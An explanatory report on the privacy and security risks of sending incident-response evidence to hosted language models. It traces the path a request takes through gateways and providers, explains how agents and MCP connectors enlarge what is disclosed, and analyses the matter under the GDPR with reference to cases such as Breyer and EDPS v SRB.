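# Data Protection Risks of Using Hosted Language Models for Security Forensics

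## What security investigators send to hosted models

People who investigate break-ins to an organisation's computers work mostly from text, such as log entries, e-mails, commands and fragments of code. Many of them now give some of that text to large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude. The best-known models run on computers the investigator does not control, so an analyst who asks one for help with a log sends another company a copy of the log. It may contain staff names, customers' addresses, working passwords and a fairly good description of the network's structure.

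Much of this material passes through a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and handles security alerts. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes how junior analysts on the first tier sort the incoming alerts, most of which turn out to be harmless, and pass the serious ones up to colleagues who investigate in depth. The analysts' main source is usually a SIEM (security information and event management) system, a searchable store of event logs from across the organisation.

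Incident response is the work of containing, investigating and repairing a security breach. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) observe that recovery used to take a day or two and now often takes weeks or months. They also list third parties among those with a role in incident response, so the victim may already have shared the evidence with outsiders before anyone sends it to a hosted model. Digital forensics is the stricter discipline of examining data so that the findings can be relied on later. NIST's glossary entry for *digital forensics* includes a strict chain of custody, meaning a record of who held the evidence and when. A model provider that receives a copy of the evidence arguably belongs in that record.

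### What the models do in an investigation

Singh and colleagues studied everyday use by examining 3,090 queries that 45 SOC analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey that summarises the study, 31% of the queries concerned understanding, analysing or writing commands, and 22% concerned writing and editing text. Decoding scripts belongs in the first group. Attackers disguise their code by encoding it or splitting it into pieces, and a model can often make it readable again and explain what it does. The study covers a single organisation and an old model, and 41% of the interactions were one-off conversations.

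Building a timeline takes more evidence. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions such as which machines the attackers infected and what steps they took in what order. A single incident can produce millions of log entries, far too many to send, so the system first runs fixed searches over the logs, condenses the matches into summaries and picks out those closest to the question. It then assembles the prompt, which is everything a program sends to a model in one request. The prompt holds the question, the selected extracts with the name of the file each came from, and a short description of the network that gives its address ranges, domain name and key infrastructure. This filtering reduces the volume of data far more than it reduces the confidentiality risk, because the remaining extracts are the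 most revealing part of the evidence and the network description is sent with every question.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) covers both alert sorting and report writing. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a university SOC for about fourteen months and built an assistant that investigates an alert and drafts the report. In the last four months, other analysts tried it on live tickets and reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. This is strong evidence that the assistant is useful, although it comes from volunteers at one site, and it explains why a ban on such tools is hard to sustain. Because the assistant drafts these reports, a typical prompt contains whatever a typical closing report needs, including which device raised the alert and who it belonged to.

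### An invented case

The following case is invented, and so are its figures. An engineering firm in the EU with 1,200 employees discovers an intrusion and hires an outside response firm. The evidence consists of:

- 20,000 log events
- 1,200 staff account names
- 300 customer e-mail addresses
- 14 credentials (passwords, keys and anything else that proves identity to a system), of which 5 are still valid
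- a map of 60 hosts, that is, computers on the network
- one malicious script

Models take in text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, of ordinary English. The ratio will differ for log lines, but if each event in the invented case comes to 150 tokens, one pass over the logs is 20,000 × 150 = 3 million tokens.

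No single request can hold that much evidence. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives 1 million tokens as the most the company's models can process at once, and the instructions and the answer count towards that limit along with the evidence. Three full requests would hold 19,998 events and leave no room for a question, so sending all the events takes at least four requests. In practice, responders would soon switch to searching the evidence first, as Cadet and colleagues do, or letting software search it.

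### The path of one request

Suppose an analyst at the response firm in the invented case picks out 200 events, about 30,000 tokens, and asks which account the intruder used first. The analyst sees a text box, but the tool combines the question and events with standing instructions and any background its makers thought the model would need. It then sends all of this from the analyst's machine to the hosted model through an API (application programming interface), the agreed format in which one program calls another.

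Many organisations route such calls through a gateway, a server that checks who may use which model, tracks the cost and often logs the traffic. The connection from the analyst's machine is encrypted, but a gateway that inspects the traffic decrypts the prompt and handles it as plain text before encrypting it again to send it on. At that point, the 200 events are still inside the response firm if it runs the gateway itself, but another company has them if the firm rents the gateway as a service.

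The evidence may next pass to a reseller or a cloud platform. A firm can buy access to a model from its developer, from a large cloud company that offers many developers' models, or as part of a security product whose maker has its own contract with one of those. Some cloud platforms run the model on their own machines, so the developer need not receive the prompt, while others forward the prompt to the developer. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the model's name or the text box who receives the evidence.

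When the prompt reaches the model provider, the provider checks the customer's access key, usually runs the text through automated filters, and has the model compute an answer. The provider relies on subcontractors, such as the data centre's owner or a company that supplies monitoring or customer support, and some of these may be able to reach the data. The answer returns by the same route. Answers in this kind of work tend to repeat the evidence ("the account *x* logged in from address *y* at 02:14"), so each company on the route that can read the prompt can usually read the finding too. Encryption between these companies keeps out eavesdroppers but does not hide the data from the companies themselves.

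All of this describes a hosted model, which runs on a provider's computers and which customers reach over the internet, usually through an API. The alternative is to use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its output) anyone may download and run on hardware of their choice. Such a model is self-run when the investigating organisation operates it on infrastructure it controls, either on its premises or in rented capacity. The data then takes a much shorter path, though rented capacity still involves the company that supplies it.

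### Why an agent sends more than the analyst selected

In the example above, a person chose the 200 events. With an agent, a person no longer has to choose the data. An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop. The model outputs a request for information, the program fetches it and adds it to the prompt, and the model then outputs either another request or a final answer.

An analyst using the assistant that Banstola and colleagues built enters only a ticket number. The program retrieves the full ticket and checks the suspicious outside address against threat-intelligence services. It then searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted that address, looks up which device was using the machine's network address at the time, and consults a register that links the device to a person. By the end, the prompt contains an internal address, a device name and the identity of a member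 of the university. The researchers ran the model on a machine inside the SOC to keep these details within the organisation's network. If the model were hosted, every result would go to the provider. The tools were also read-only, which is a sound precaution against an agent damaging something but does not limit what is disclosed to the provider.

Banstola and colleagues wrote their own small set of tools. A common alternative is a ready-made connector that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to data sources and software. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, and its maintainers report close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Hilgert, Jakobs and colleagues (2025) describe its parts in *Chances and Challenges of the Model Context Protocol in Digital Forensics*. The host is the application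 in which the analyst works, and it communicates with the model. A client inside the host maintains the connection to one server. The server is a program that provides access to a particular source, such as a log store or a copy of a disk, through a list of named tools. The model selects the tool and the search terms.

Evidence is therefore transferred twice. The first transfer, from server to host, may stay within one building. The host then sends the result to the model as part of the next prompt, and if the model is hosted, the evidence leaves the site. A security review that covers only the connector can easily approve the first transfer and miss the second.

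How much data reaches the hosted model depends largely on how the server was written. Hilgert and colleagues compare two ways to find out which groups a Windows user account belongs to. One server returns the contents of the Windows registry, a large settings database, for the model to interpret. The other does the lookup itself and returns only the group membership. They are mainly concerned with reliability, and argue from the design, without measurements, that a model makes fewer mistakes when it has less to interpret. The second design also discloses less data. In a hypothetical investigation, a tool that returns every event mentioning a given host might send hundreds of account names, while a tool built to find the first outside login on that host would send one line.

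The tools page of the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, and that the software should show the call's inputs beforehand. This gives limited protection because an analyst who approves a search can see the search terms but not the results, which may include a log line containing a password. The page also recommends, but does not require, that software validate results before passing them to the model, which is the more useful safeguard here. Search terms can be exposed too. A server can have some of them copied into the headers of a web request, where equipment along the network can see them, so the page warns developers not to mark passwords or personal details for such copying.

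Bansal writes in *Building privacy-safe MCP servers* that an AI connected through an MCP server inherits an organisation's access "but not their controls". A junior analyst with access to the whole log store may still know not to open the human resources folder, but an agent with the same access may open it unless someone has built the restriction into the server. Bansal also reports that the security firm Knostic had found 1,862 MCP servers exposed on the public internet by mid-2025. Knostic sampled 119 of them, and all accepted requests without a login. A badly configured connector can therefore leak evidence to strangers without the model provider being involved.

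Then there is repetition. A model has no memory of its own between requests, so something has to supply the earlier part of the conversation each time. In the standard arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the customer's software sends the full history with every request, and that history includes the results of earlier tool calls. If each of *n* calls returns *k* tokens, and the software drops nothing, the requests together carry

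*k* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens of results. Let an agent in the invented case make twelve searches, one after another, each returning 200 events or 30,000 tokens. The distinct evidence is 360,000 tokens. The total sent is 30,000 × 78 = 2.34 million, not far short of a full pass over the logs.

The provider learns no more from the twelfth copy of an event than from the first, so the larger figure overstates the loss of secrecy. But repetition prolongs the effect of a mistake. If the second search returns one of the five valid credentials, that credential goes out in eleven separate requests, and a gateway or the provider may record each one. The password keeps being sent until the investigator starts a new conversation, even if they ask the model to disregard it.

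Both large American providers also offer to store the conversation on their servers, so that investigators send only new messages. The evidence then crosses the network fewer times, but the provider keeps it between turns. According to its guide to conversation state, OpenAI still charges for all the earlier tokens in such a chat as input.

### Processing, storing, reading and training

People who ask whether a hosted model is "safe" for evidence often don't distinguish between processing a prompt and storing it. To process a prompt, the provider's computers must hold the text in memory, in readable form, while they compute an answer. The prompt is stored if a copy remains after the provider returns the answer. Providers call this retention.

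Access concerns whether staff may read the stored copy. A prompt may remain unopened until its deletion date, or an employee may read it the same day because an automated filter flagged it as possible misuse. Such filters look for text like malicious scripts and attack commands, so staff are probably more likely to read a forensic prompt than a request to tidy up a letter. Finally, training means using the text to adjust a model's parameters. Customers seem to fear this outcome most, and it is the hardest to reverse because deleting the stored prompt afterwards does not remove its influence from the model.

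A promise about one of the four does not cover the other three. OpenAI promises not to train on customers' API data without their explicit consent, but according to the same guide, it saves responses for 30 days by default. The word "stateless" can also be misread as a promise not to store data. Anthropic uses it for an interface that expects the full history with each request. It separately lists that interface as eligible for zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing, subject to stated exceptions. This second arrangement would be unnecessary if "stateless" already meant that nothing was stored.

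Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. "Processing" covers nearly anything done with that data, including storing it, reading it and training a model on it. The controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf.

In the hypothetical case, the 1,200 account names and 300 customer addresses are personal data on any ordinary reading. The engineering firm is their controller because it collected them for its own business. The response firm and the model provider would usually want to be classed as processors. Whether the provider qualifies depends on what it does with the prompt after answering. If it trains its next model on the evidence, it is pursuing its own purpose, which weakens its claim to be a processor.

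## Sorting the evidence before any of it is sent

Before sending a piece of evidence to a hosted model, an investigator needs to know whether it is personal data and what harm would follow if an outsider read it. The outsider might be an employee of the model provider, or a criminal who has broken into the provider's systems.

The two answers often differ. An API key is a secret that one program uses to access another. It may be nobody's personal data and still give access to every system a company has. An employee's name is personal data even if the company publishes it on its website. A lawyer looking for names or an engineer looking for secrets could therefore let the other kind of data through.

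*Privacy-preserving security operations* (Iavich and Iashvili, 2025) lists usernames, IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on a network), e-mail addresses and web addresses among the data SOCs collect, and treats them all as personal data. This is a sensible default for logs, but it doesn't cover keys and network diagrams, which an intruder would probably want first.

### A procedure

1. Split the evidence into items. Whole files are too coarse, because logs mix free text with identifiers and code-like fragments, as Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) note in *LLM4Log*, a review of 145 papers on analysing logs with language models. One line can hold a name, an address and a password.
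2. For each item, ask whether the organisation could connect it to a living person, using everything it holds or could lawfully obtain. If it could, check whether the item reveals anything that Articles 9 and 10 of the GDPR single out, such as illness or crime.
3. Imagine that a competent stranger has the item, and write down the worst thing they could realistically do with it, to the organisation or to anyone it concerns.
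4. Grade the whole prompt. It gets at least the grade of its most harmful item.

No law prescribes grades of harm, but three are enough here. Harm is low if a stranger who obtained the item would learn little that they could not find elsewhere. It is moderate if the item would help them deceive someone or plan an attack, and high if it would give them direct access to the organisation's systems or seriously hurt a person. How fast the organisation can make the item useless also matters. An administrator can replace a password in minutes, but a network's layout may stay the same for years.

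The fourth step includes "at least" because items can be more sensitive together than separately. A description of a software flaw or a list of machines is of limited use to an attacker on its own, but a prompt containing both would reveal which machines to attack and how.

Evidence still needs protection after a breach. The intruder may have seen only part of the network, other criminals have not seen any of it, and the GDPR still applies to personal data that has been stolen. Some analysts will object that the intruder has already seen everything, which is a fair point about the malicious code, since the intruder brought it.

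### Credentials

An account name such as *m.keller* is personal data. Leaking it alone does little harm, since many organisations form account names from staff names by a pattern outsiders can guess. If its password leaks too, the harm depends on what the account can access.

Systems usually store a hash of a password instead of the password itself. Sharing a hash can be unsafe even though the calculation that produces it is impractical to reverse, because a thief can run the same calculation on millions of likely passwords and look for a match. On some Windows networks, the thief doesn't even need the password, because the system accepts the hash as proof of identity. Investigators should therefore give a hash the same grade as its password unless they know that the password is strong and that no system accepts the hash directly. A hash listed with an account name is also personal data.

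Service keys belong to programs. A backup program's key contains no information about any person, but a thief may be able to use it to reach a copy of all the organisation's data, usually without a second login step. If the organisation issued the key to one developer, the log of its use also raises a privacy concern, because it records what that developer did.

A session token is the string a website issues after login so the user doesn't have to enter the password again. The site treats whoever presents the token as that user, so a thief who steals it can skip the password and usually the second login step. The token is personal data because it belongs to one user's session. Most tokens expire, some within minutes and others after weeks, so one from this morning's log deserves more care than one from last year's.

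Expired credentials are less harmful than active ones, but they still carry risk. An attacker could guess the next password from an old one such as *Spring2026!*, and the owner may still use the old one for a private account.

### Network topology

An organisation can often work out from its own records who had an internal address such as 10.0.4.17, and the assistant that Banstola and colleagues built does this automatically. The address of a laptop that one person uses is therefore personal data when the organisation holds it, even though the address names nobody and a stranger on the internet cannot connect to it directly. The address of a shared printer generally is not personal data.

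Both of the usual conventions for naming hosts reveal information about the organisation. If it names laptops after their users, a list of hosts is partly a list of staff. A name based on function, such as *payroll-db-01*, identifies no one but shows an outsider which server is worth attacking.

A network diagram may contain no personal data apart from an administrator's name in the corner, but it shows which machines can reach which others, and therefore how to get from an ordinary laptop to the valuable server. Cormack (2016), in *Incident Response*, an article on how response teams can work within the GDPR, points out that information about vulnerable systems can be used to compromise them as well as to protect them. Network diagrams are the clearest example of evidence that should be withheld on security grounds even though it would pass a privacy check.

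### Exploit artifacts

Exploit artifacts are the material an attack leaves behind, such as malicious code, attack commands and the addresses of control servers. Most attacks use machines that the attacker has taken over from someone else, so the outside "attackers" in a response team's logs are, according to Cormack, almost certainly victims themselves. An attacking address may belong to a household with a hijacked router. Sending that address to a model does the investigating organisation little harm, but it may still be personal data, and a summary that calls its owner the attacker may be false.

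Artifacts can also contain stolen files. Intruders often gather documents into an archive before sending them out, and a script written for one victim may contain that victim's passwords. Cormack notes that what people report to a response team ranges from a single infected e-mail to a company's entire customer database, and that examining a compromised computer can produce very large amounts of relevant and irrelevant data.

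If a script's author has encoded its contents, a search for names and passwords finds nothing. An analyst who wants the model to decode the script would have to send it to the provider before anyone could sort it. It is safer to decode the outer layers locally with ordinary tools, and to grade the script as high until someone has seen its contents.

Unlike staff names, descriptions of unpatched flaws normally contain no personal data, but they are among the most harmful parts of the evidence to disclose until the flaw is fixed. If many organisations use the affected product, disclosure can harm all of them.

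### Health, beliefs and crime

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids organisations to process special categories of personal data unless a listed exception applies. These categories are data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify someone; and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation.

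Security evidence tends to contain special categories of personal data by accident. A log of the web pages that staff opened may show one employee reading about an illness and another visiting a union's site. E-mail subject lines and file names can reveal similar details, and a copied personnel folder will probably hold sick notes. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 9 of the GDPR also covers data that reveal such matters indirectly, as a spouse's name can reveal sexual orientation. It is uncertain how far this applies to web logs. Repeated visits to one clinic's booking page are stronger evidence about the visitor's health than a single visit to a health page, which proves very little.

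Article 10 covers personal data about criminal convictions and offences. An organisation may process such data only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it. Background checks on job applicants are an obvious example, but the investigation's own conclusions are easier to overlook. An analyst who asks a model whether a named employee copied the customer list before resigning is writing about a suspected crime. In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court treated information about criminal proceedings as data about offences even if no conviction followed. It is less clear whether a private suspicion counts before any proceedings begin, so investigators should mark such prompts and ask a lawyer.

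### Identifiable by whom?

The definition of personal data in Article 4(1) GDPR covers both direct and indirect identification. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. The definition leaves open whose abilities count when one organisation can identify the person and another cannot, as happens when an investigator sends a log to a model provider.

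*Breyer* (C-582/14, 2016) concerned dynamic IP addresses, which internet providers reassign from time to time. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal government websites storing their visitors' addresses. The websites' operator could not tell who had used an address, but the visitors' internet providers could. The Court held that the addresses were personal data for the operator if it had legal means of identifying visitors with the providers' help. It noted that German law appeared to provide such means in the event of a cyberattack, because the operator could go to the authorities, who could obtain the visitor's name in order to prosecute.

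The victim of an intrusion is in that position, so under *Breyer* an organisation that could use a similar legal route should treat the outside IP addresses in its logs as personal data, except where an address plainly belongs to a company's server. The model provider, which is not the victim, has no obvious legal route to the internet company's records, so the same address might not be personal data for the provider.

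### When the investigator replaces names with codes

An organisation pseudonymises data when it replaces identifiers with substitutes and keeps the information needed to reverse the replacement in a separate, protected place. The leading case is *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU in 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment carried a random code, which only the Board could use to identify the person who wrote it.

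Some of the authors complained that the Board had never told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's institutions, found in their favour, and the dispute went to court. The case arose under a separate regulation for those institutions, but courts are to interpret the provisions it shares with the GDPR in the same way.

The Court rejected the EDPS's argument that coded data are always personal data because somebody holds the key. The comments remained personal data for the Board, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, but only if Deloitte could not undo the coding while it handled the comments and could not identify who wrote them by other means, such as cross-checking with other information. A means of identification does not count if the risk of identification is insignificant in practice, for example because the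 law forbids it or because it would take disproportionate time, money and labour.

This helps the sender less than it may seem. The Court of Justice of the EU also held that data which seem impersonal can become personal when the sender makes them available to someone with reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. The data are then personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the sender. The Court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), explains that the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the controller can identify them when it collects the data. The Board therefore had to tell the shareholders that Deloitte would receive their data, even if Deloitte could not identify them.

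An invented log line shows how both judgments apply. It records that *m.keller* logged in to the host *FIN-LT-07* from the outside address 203.0.113.24 at 02:14. If the analyst sends the line unchanged, in a prompt that also gives the company's domain name, it is personal data for everyone who receives it. If the analyst first changes *m.keller* to *user-0417* and the company keeps the table of codes, the line is still personal data for the company. Whether it is personal data for the provider depends on several details.

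- If an agent looks up *FIN-LT-07* in the company's device register, the result puts Keller's name into the next prompt and the code no longer hides anything.
- The host name hints at the finance department. If that department has four members and the company's website lists them, one more detail may settle who it was. The Court has taken such combinations seriously before, when it asked whether readers of an EU body's press release could identify an unnamed person with help from the internet.
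- The outside address may be Keller's home connection. If Keller also uses the provider's chatbot at home, the provider may already have that address in its own records beside an e-mail address.

A contract that forbids the provider from identifying anyone helps, but the Court referred to identification prohibited by law, and it is debatable whether a contractual ban is equivalent to a legal one.

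A model provider could also identify people more easily than Deloitte could. Deloitte received comments that the Board had filtered and grouped, with duplicates merged. A provider receives a timestamped record of what particular people did at one company, often with the company's name attached. Coded logs will therefore often still be personal data for the provider, although a short extract with every identifier coded might not be.

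Coding a log is still useful because it limits what a stranger can do with it, and it need not slow a SOC down much. When Iavich and Iashvili moved identifiers into a separate store and left tokens in their place, along with four other privacy measures, the system's throughput fell by 11% and detection was no worse. They used synthetic traffic, so the results may not hold on a real network. When sorting evidence, the controller should keep marking a coded log as personal data as long as the controller itself has the key or another way to identify the people in it.

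### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would have changed Article 4(1) of the GDPR so that information is not personal data for one organisation merely because another can identify the person. The change was meant to make the law on pseudonymisation more certain, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*.

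Supporters and opponents disagree about how much this would have changed. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a blog post supporting the amendment, presents it as writing *Breyer* and *EDPS v SRB* into law. The digital-rights network EDRi reads the judgment more narrowly. Its *When data relate to us* argues that identifiability depends on what anyone could reasonably do with the information, and that the amendment would let companies escape the GDPR by claiming they cannot identify people.

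The supporters are closer to the judgment on recipients, because the Court clearly accepted that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. But the proposal went further than the Court on onward transfers. Under the proposal, data would not have become personal for an organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the people in it, whereas the Court held that making data available to such a recipient can have that effect. This difference would have mattered to an investigator sending coded logs to a provider that could identify the people in them.

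A leaked draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the amendment in February 2026, the privacy professionals' association IAPP reported. The Council's presidency kept it out in a later note, citing the position of most delegations. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October. According to White (2026), in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that position keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation.

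The Council cannot change the law alone. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported that talks with the European Parliament would begin once Parliament's members had agreed their own position. Tar (2026) reports in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* that Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting that position, has said the definition should stay as it is. In mid-November, the German news site Netzpolitik still listed the GDPR amendments as planned on its topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*. The old definition therefore applies in December 2026, and the Commission's version looks unlikely to replace it.

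The Council also deleted a proposed Article 41a, which mattered more for daily work. According to Truth on the Market, the article would have let the Commission specify when pseudonymisation takes data outside the GDPR. Without it, investigators have no official method for pseudonymising a log and must apply the Court's test to each one.

### The invented case, sorted

The table lists grades for the evidence in the invented case as the response firm finds it, before anyone removes or codes anything. The personal-data column is filled in from the engineering firm's point of view.

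| Item | Personal data? | Articles 9 and 10 | Harm if an outsider reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 log events | Mostly yes, through account names and addresses | Possible in web addresses, subject lines and file names, and in notes that name a suspect | High until someone has searched them for credentials, then usually moderate |
| 1,200 staff account names | Yes | Unlikely from the names alone | Low for one name; moderate for the full list, which helps with password guessing and fake e-mails |
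| 300 customer e-mail addresses | Yes, apart from any shared mailboxes such as *info@* | Unlikely | Moderate: a criminal could send customers false invoices that mention the breach |
| 5 valid credentials | Yes if they belong to a person's account; usually no for a program's key | No | High until the firm replaces them |
| 9 credentials that no longer work | As for the valid ones | No | Low to moderate: they may reveal password habits or work on another site |
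| Map of 60 hosts | Only where a label or host name points to a person | No | High, and slow to put right |
| One malicious script | Unknown until decoded; yes if it contains stolen personal files or staff accounts | Possible in stolen files | High until decoded; low if it proves to be generic code |

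## Deciding whether the GDPR permits the analysis

The GDPR does not ban sending forensic evidence to a hosted model, and it does not exempt security work either. A controller can work out whether a particular use is lawful by asking, in order:

1. Is there a lawful basis for the analysis, including the use of an outside model?
2. Does the analysis serve the purpose for which the organisation collected the data, or a compatible one?
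3. Does the prompt contain only the personal data that the question requires?
4. Will the data be secure on the way to the provider and once it arrives?
5. Have the people concerned had notice, and do the rules on monitoring employees allow it?
6. Does the use require an impact assessment, and has someone completed it?

In the invented case, the engineering firm is the controller, so it has to pass these tests even though an analyst at the response firm writes the prompt. The tests cover only personal data, so evidence that passes them still needs the separate check for harm.

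### Legitimate interests

Article 6(1) of the GDPR lists six lawful bases for processing personal data, at least one of which must apply. Consent is of little use in an investigation, because employees can seldom refuse their employer freely and the company cannot ask the intruder for consent. Most companies will rely on Article 6(1)(f), which allows processing that is necessary for the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned override them.

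Recital 49 directly supports this basis. It treats processing that is "strictly necessary and proportionate" for network and information security as a legitimate interest, and it names incident response teams and providers of security services. However, recitals explain the intent behind the binding articles, as ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals* notes, and do not replace the test in Article 6(1)(f). The English text of Recital 49 also never calls the interest overriding, although VeraSafe's *Recital 49 Network and information security as overriding legitimate interest* prints it under that title.

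The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, divides that test into three steps. Under its *Guidelines 1/2024* on legitimate interests (2026), adopted in final form on 10 November, a controller must pass all three and should document its reasoning before the processing starts.

The first step is to check that the interest is lawful, clearly stated, and real at the time of the processing. "Finding out which accounts the intruder controls, so that we can lock them" qualifies. "Improving our security analytics" is too vague, and keeping the evidence in case a better model becomes available next year is too speculative.

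In the second step, necessity, the controller must ask whether it could reasonably achieve the same end just as effectively by means that intrude less on people's rights. In the invented case, the investigation itself easily passes this test, because nobody can trace an intruder through a network without reading login records. The controller must assess the request to the hosted model separately. To find out which account the intruder used first, the analyst has picked out 200 events, 1% of the total, and a model may spot an unusual login among them sooner than a tired colleague would. Sending all 20,000 events would be hard to justify, since a search on the firm's own systems has already found the relevant ones.

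The last step weighs the interest against the effect on people. Cormack lists factors for doing this in incident response. The investigator's case is stronger if the incident is severe, and if many people benefit from the work and would expect it. The case is weaker if there is a high chance that someone could link the data to individuals, if the data has many recipients, or if it is used outside security. An intrusion that exposes 1,200 staff and 300 customers is serious, and they benefit from ending it. Two hundred login events reveal roughly when and where some employees worked. If the analyst codes the names and the provider neither trains on the prompt nor keeps it for long, the balance should favour the firm.

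A log of the web pages that staff opened is a harder case. Cormack points out that the same log records visits to the BBC's site and to that of Dignitas, the Swiss assisted-dying organisation, though a visit to the latter reveals far more about a person. Cormack's remedy is to open such logs only after other evidence has shown what to look for. The EDPB's 2024 draft similarly cautioned, according to the National Law Review, that some security measures involve extensive analysis of the content and metadata of communications, and that this affects the balance.

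The final guidelines are somewhat more favourable to controllers than the draft. Wery (2026), in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, a lawyer's analysis of the changes, reports that the balancing test must now take account of both the benefits of the processing and any safeguards that the GDPR already requires. An investigator who replaces account names with codes can therefore count this in favour of the analysis, even if the GDPR already required it.

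Passing the balancing test for legitimate interests does not lift the ban in Article 9 on processing special categories of data, such as health or trade union membership, because legitimate interests are not among the exceptions to that ban. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the ban can extend to a whole dataset if the controller collected sensitive and ordinary data together, could not separate them, and had no exception for the sensitive part. An investigator can usually separate them by dropping web addresses, e-mail subject lines and file names from the extract. If the investigator needs those fields to answer the question, the firm needs an exception, such as the one for legal claims, and should ask a lawyer whether it applies.

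Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when performing their official tasks. A city council's SOC would normally use Article 6(1)(e), which covers tasks in the public interest and requires a basis in law.

### Whether the outside model is necessary

Cormack, an adviser on regulation at Jisc, which runs the UK's academic network, argued in 2016 that investigating an intrusion protects the rights of the people whose data the investigation uses, even though it can look like a second intrusion on affected staff. An intruder who controls a computer can read whatever its users can read and act in their names, and the users seldom notice. Outside observers can often see the signs, but only by examining logs. Cormack also argued that response teams' habits already met most of the GDPR's requirements, because a team that mishandles information loses the trust of other teams and stops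 receiving information from them.

Cormack writes as an advocate for response teams but defends investigating convincingly. The argument does not show that a model provider needs to see the evidence, however. Cormack was considering sharing with other response teams, internet providers and banks, which could warn a victim or close an account. Even then, Cormack advised teams to consider whether they could get the security benefit without sharing personal information, and otherwise to share it only to address a clear and serious threat. A model provider cannot fix the victim's network, so the case for sharing data with it is weaker and depends entirely on the quality and speed of its analysis.

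One part of Cormack's article supports using a hosted model. EU regulators had earlier accepted automatic virus scanning of e-mail on condition that the contents stayed secret, and Cormack concluded that inspection by a computer intrudes less than inspection by a person. By the same reasoning, having a model rather than three analysts read 200 events could be a safeguard, but only if the provider's staff do not read them either.

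The most serious objection to using a hosted model concerns the necessity step. If a self-run model would do the work, the organisation does not need to send the evidence to a provider, so the lawful basis fails. *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a chapter of a training module on an EU-hosted site, recommends considering self-run models for this reason.

On a common reading of the GDPR, a controller needs no separate lawful basis to pass data to a processor, because the processor acts on the controller's behalf. The choice between a hosted and a self-run model would then fall under the rules on processors, minimisation and security rather than Article 6. The firm would still have to explain why personal data had to go to another company. This argument fails if the provider uses the prompts for its own purposes.

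A better reply is that the test counts an alternative only if the organisation can *reasonably* use it and it works *just as effectively*. In *Huber* (2008), a case about a public authority's tasks, the Court of Justice of the EU accepted that a central register of foreign residents could be necessary if it helped officials to apply the law on residence more effectively. Effectiveness therefore counts in favour of the more intrusive option, within limits. An engineering firm that has never run a model cannot reasonably set one up on the first night of an intrusion, and delay leaves the intruder in the network. According to the training module, the control an open model offers is also of little use to an organisation without the expertise to exercise it.

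The objection that an organisation could run its own model is right about those that have had time to prepare. A company that already runs a model capable of sorting logins has no obvious reason to send them elsewhere, and one that expects to use a model in every investigation cannot justify a hosted one as an emergency measure each time. The objection should usually succeed against using a hosted model for routine alert sorting, which a SOC can plan months ahead, unless tests show that the hosted model catches attacks the self-run one misses. During a serious incident, it should usually fail if no adequate self-run model is ready. It may also apply to one prompt and not another, because a small model may be good enough to summarise login records but poor at reconstructing an attack across several machines.

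### When a legal duty can serve instead

Article 6(1)(c) allows processing that is necessary to comply with a legal obligation. In security work, the most likely source of such an obligation is NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, which applies mostly to medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors. Article 21 of the directive requires them to manage security risks, including by handling incidents. Article 23 requires them to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that notification.

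The NIS2 directive calls the organisations it covers essential and important entities. According to the IAPP's *EU Digital Laws* (2026), their processing for network security may rest on a legal obligation, legitimate interests, or both. The engineering firm in the invented case is probably covered if it makes machinery or vehicles, but may well not be if it only designs bridges. Directives bind companies through national law, so the firm should cite the national provision. It should also check that the provision is current, because the EU is considering amendments to NIS2, on which the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor have given a joint opinion.

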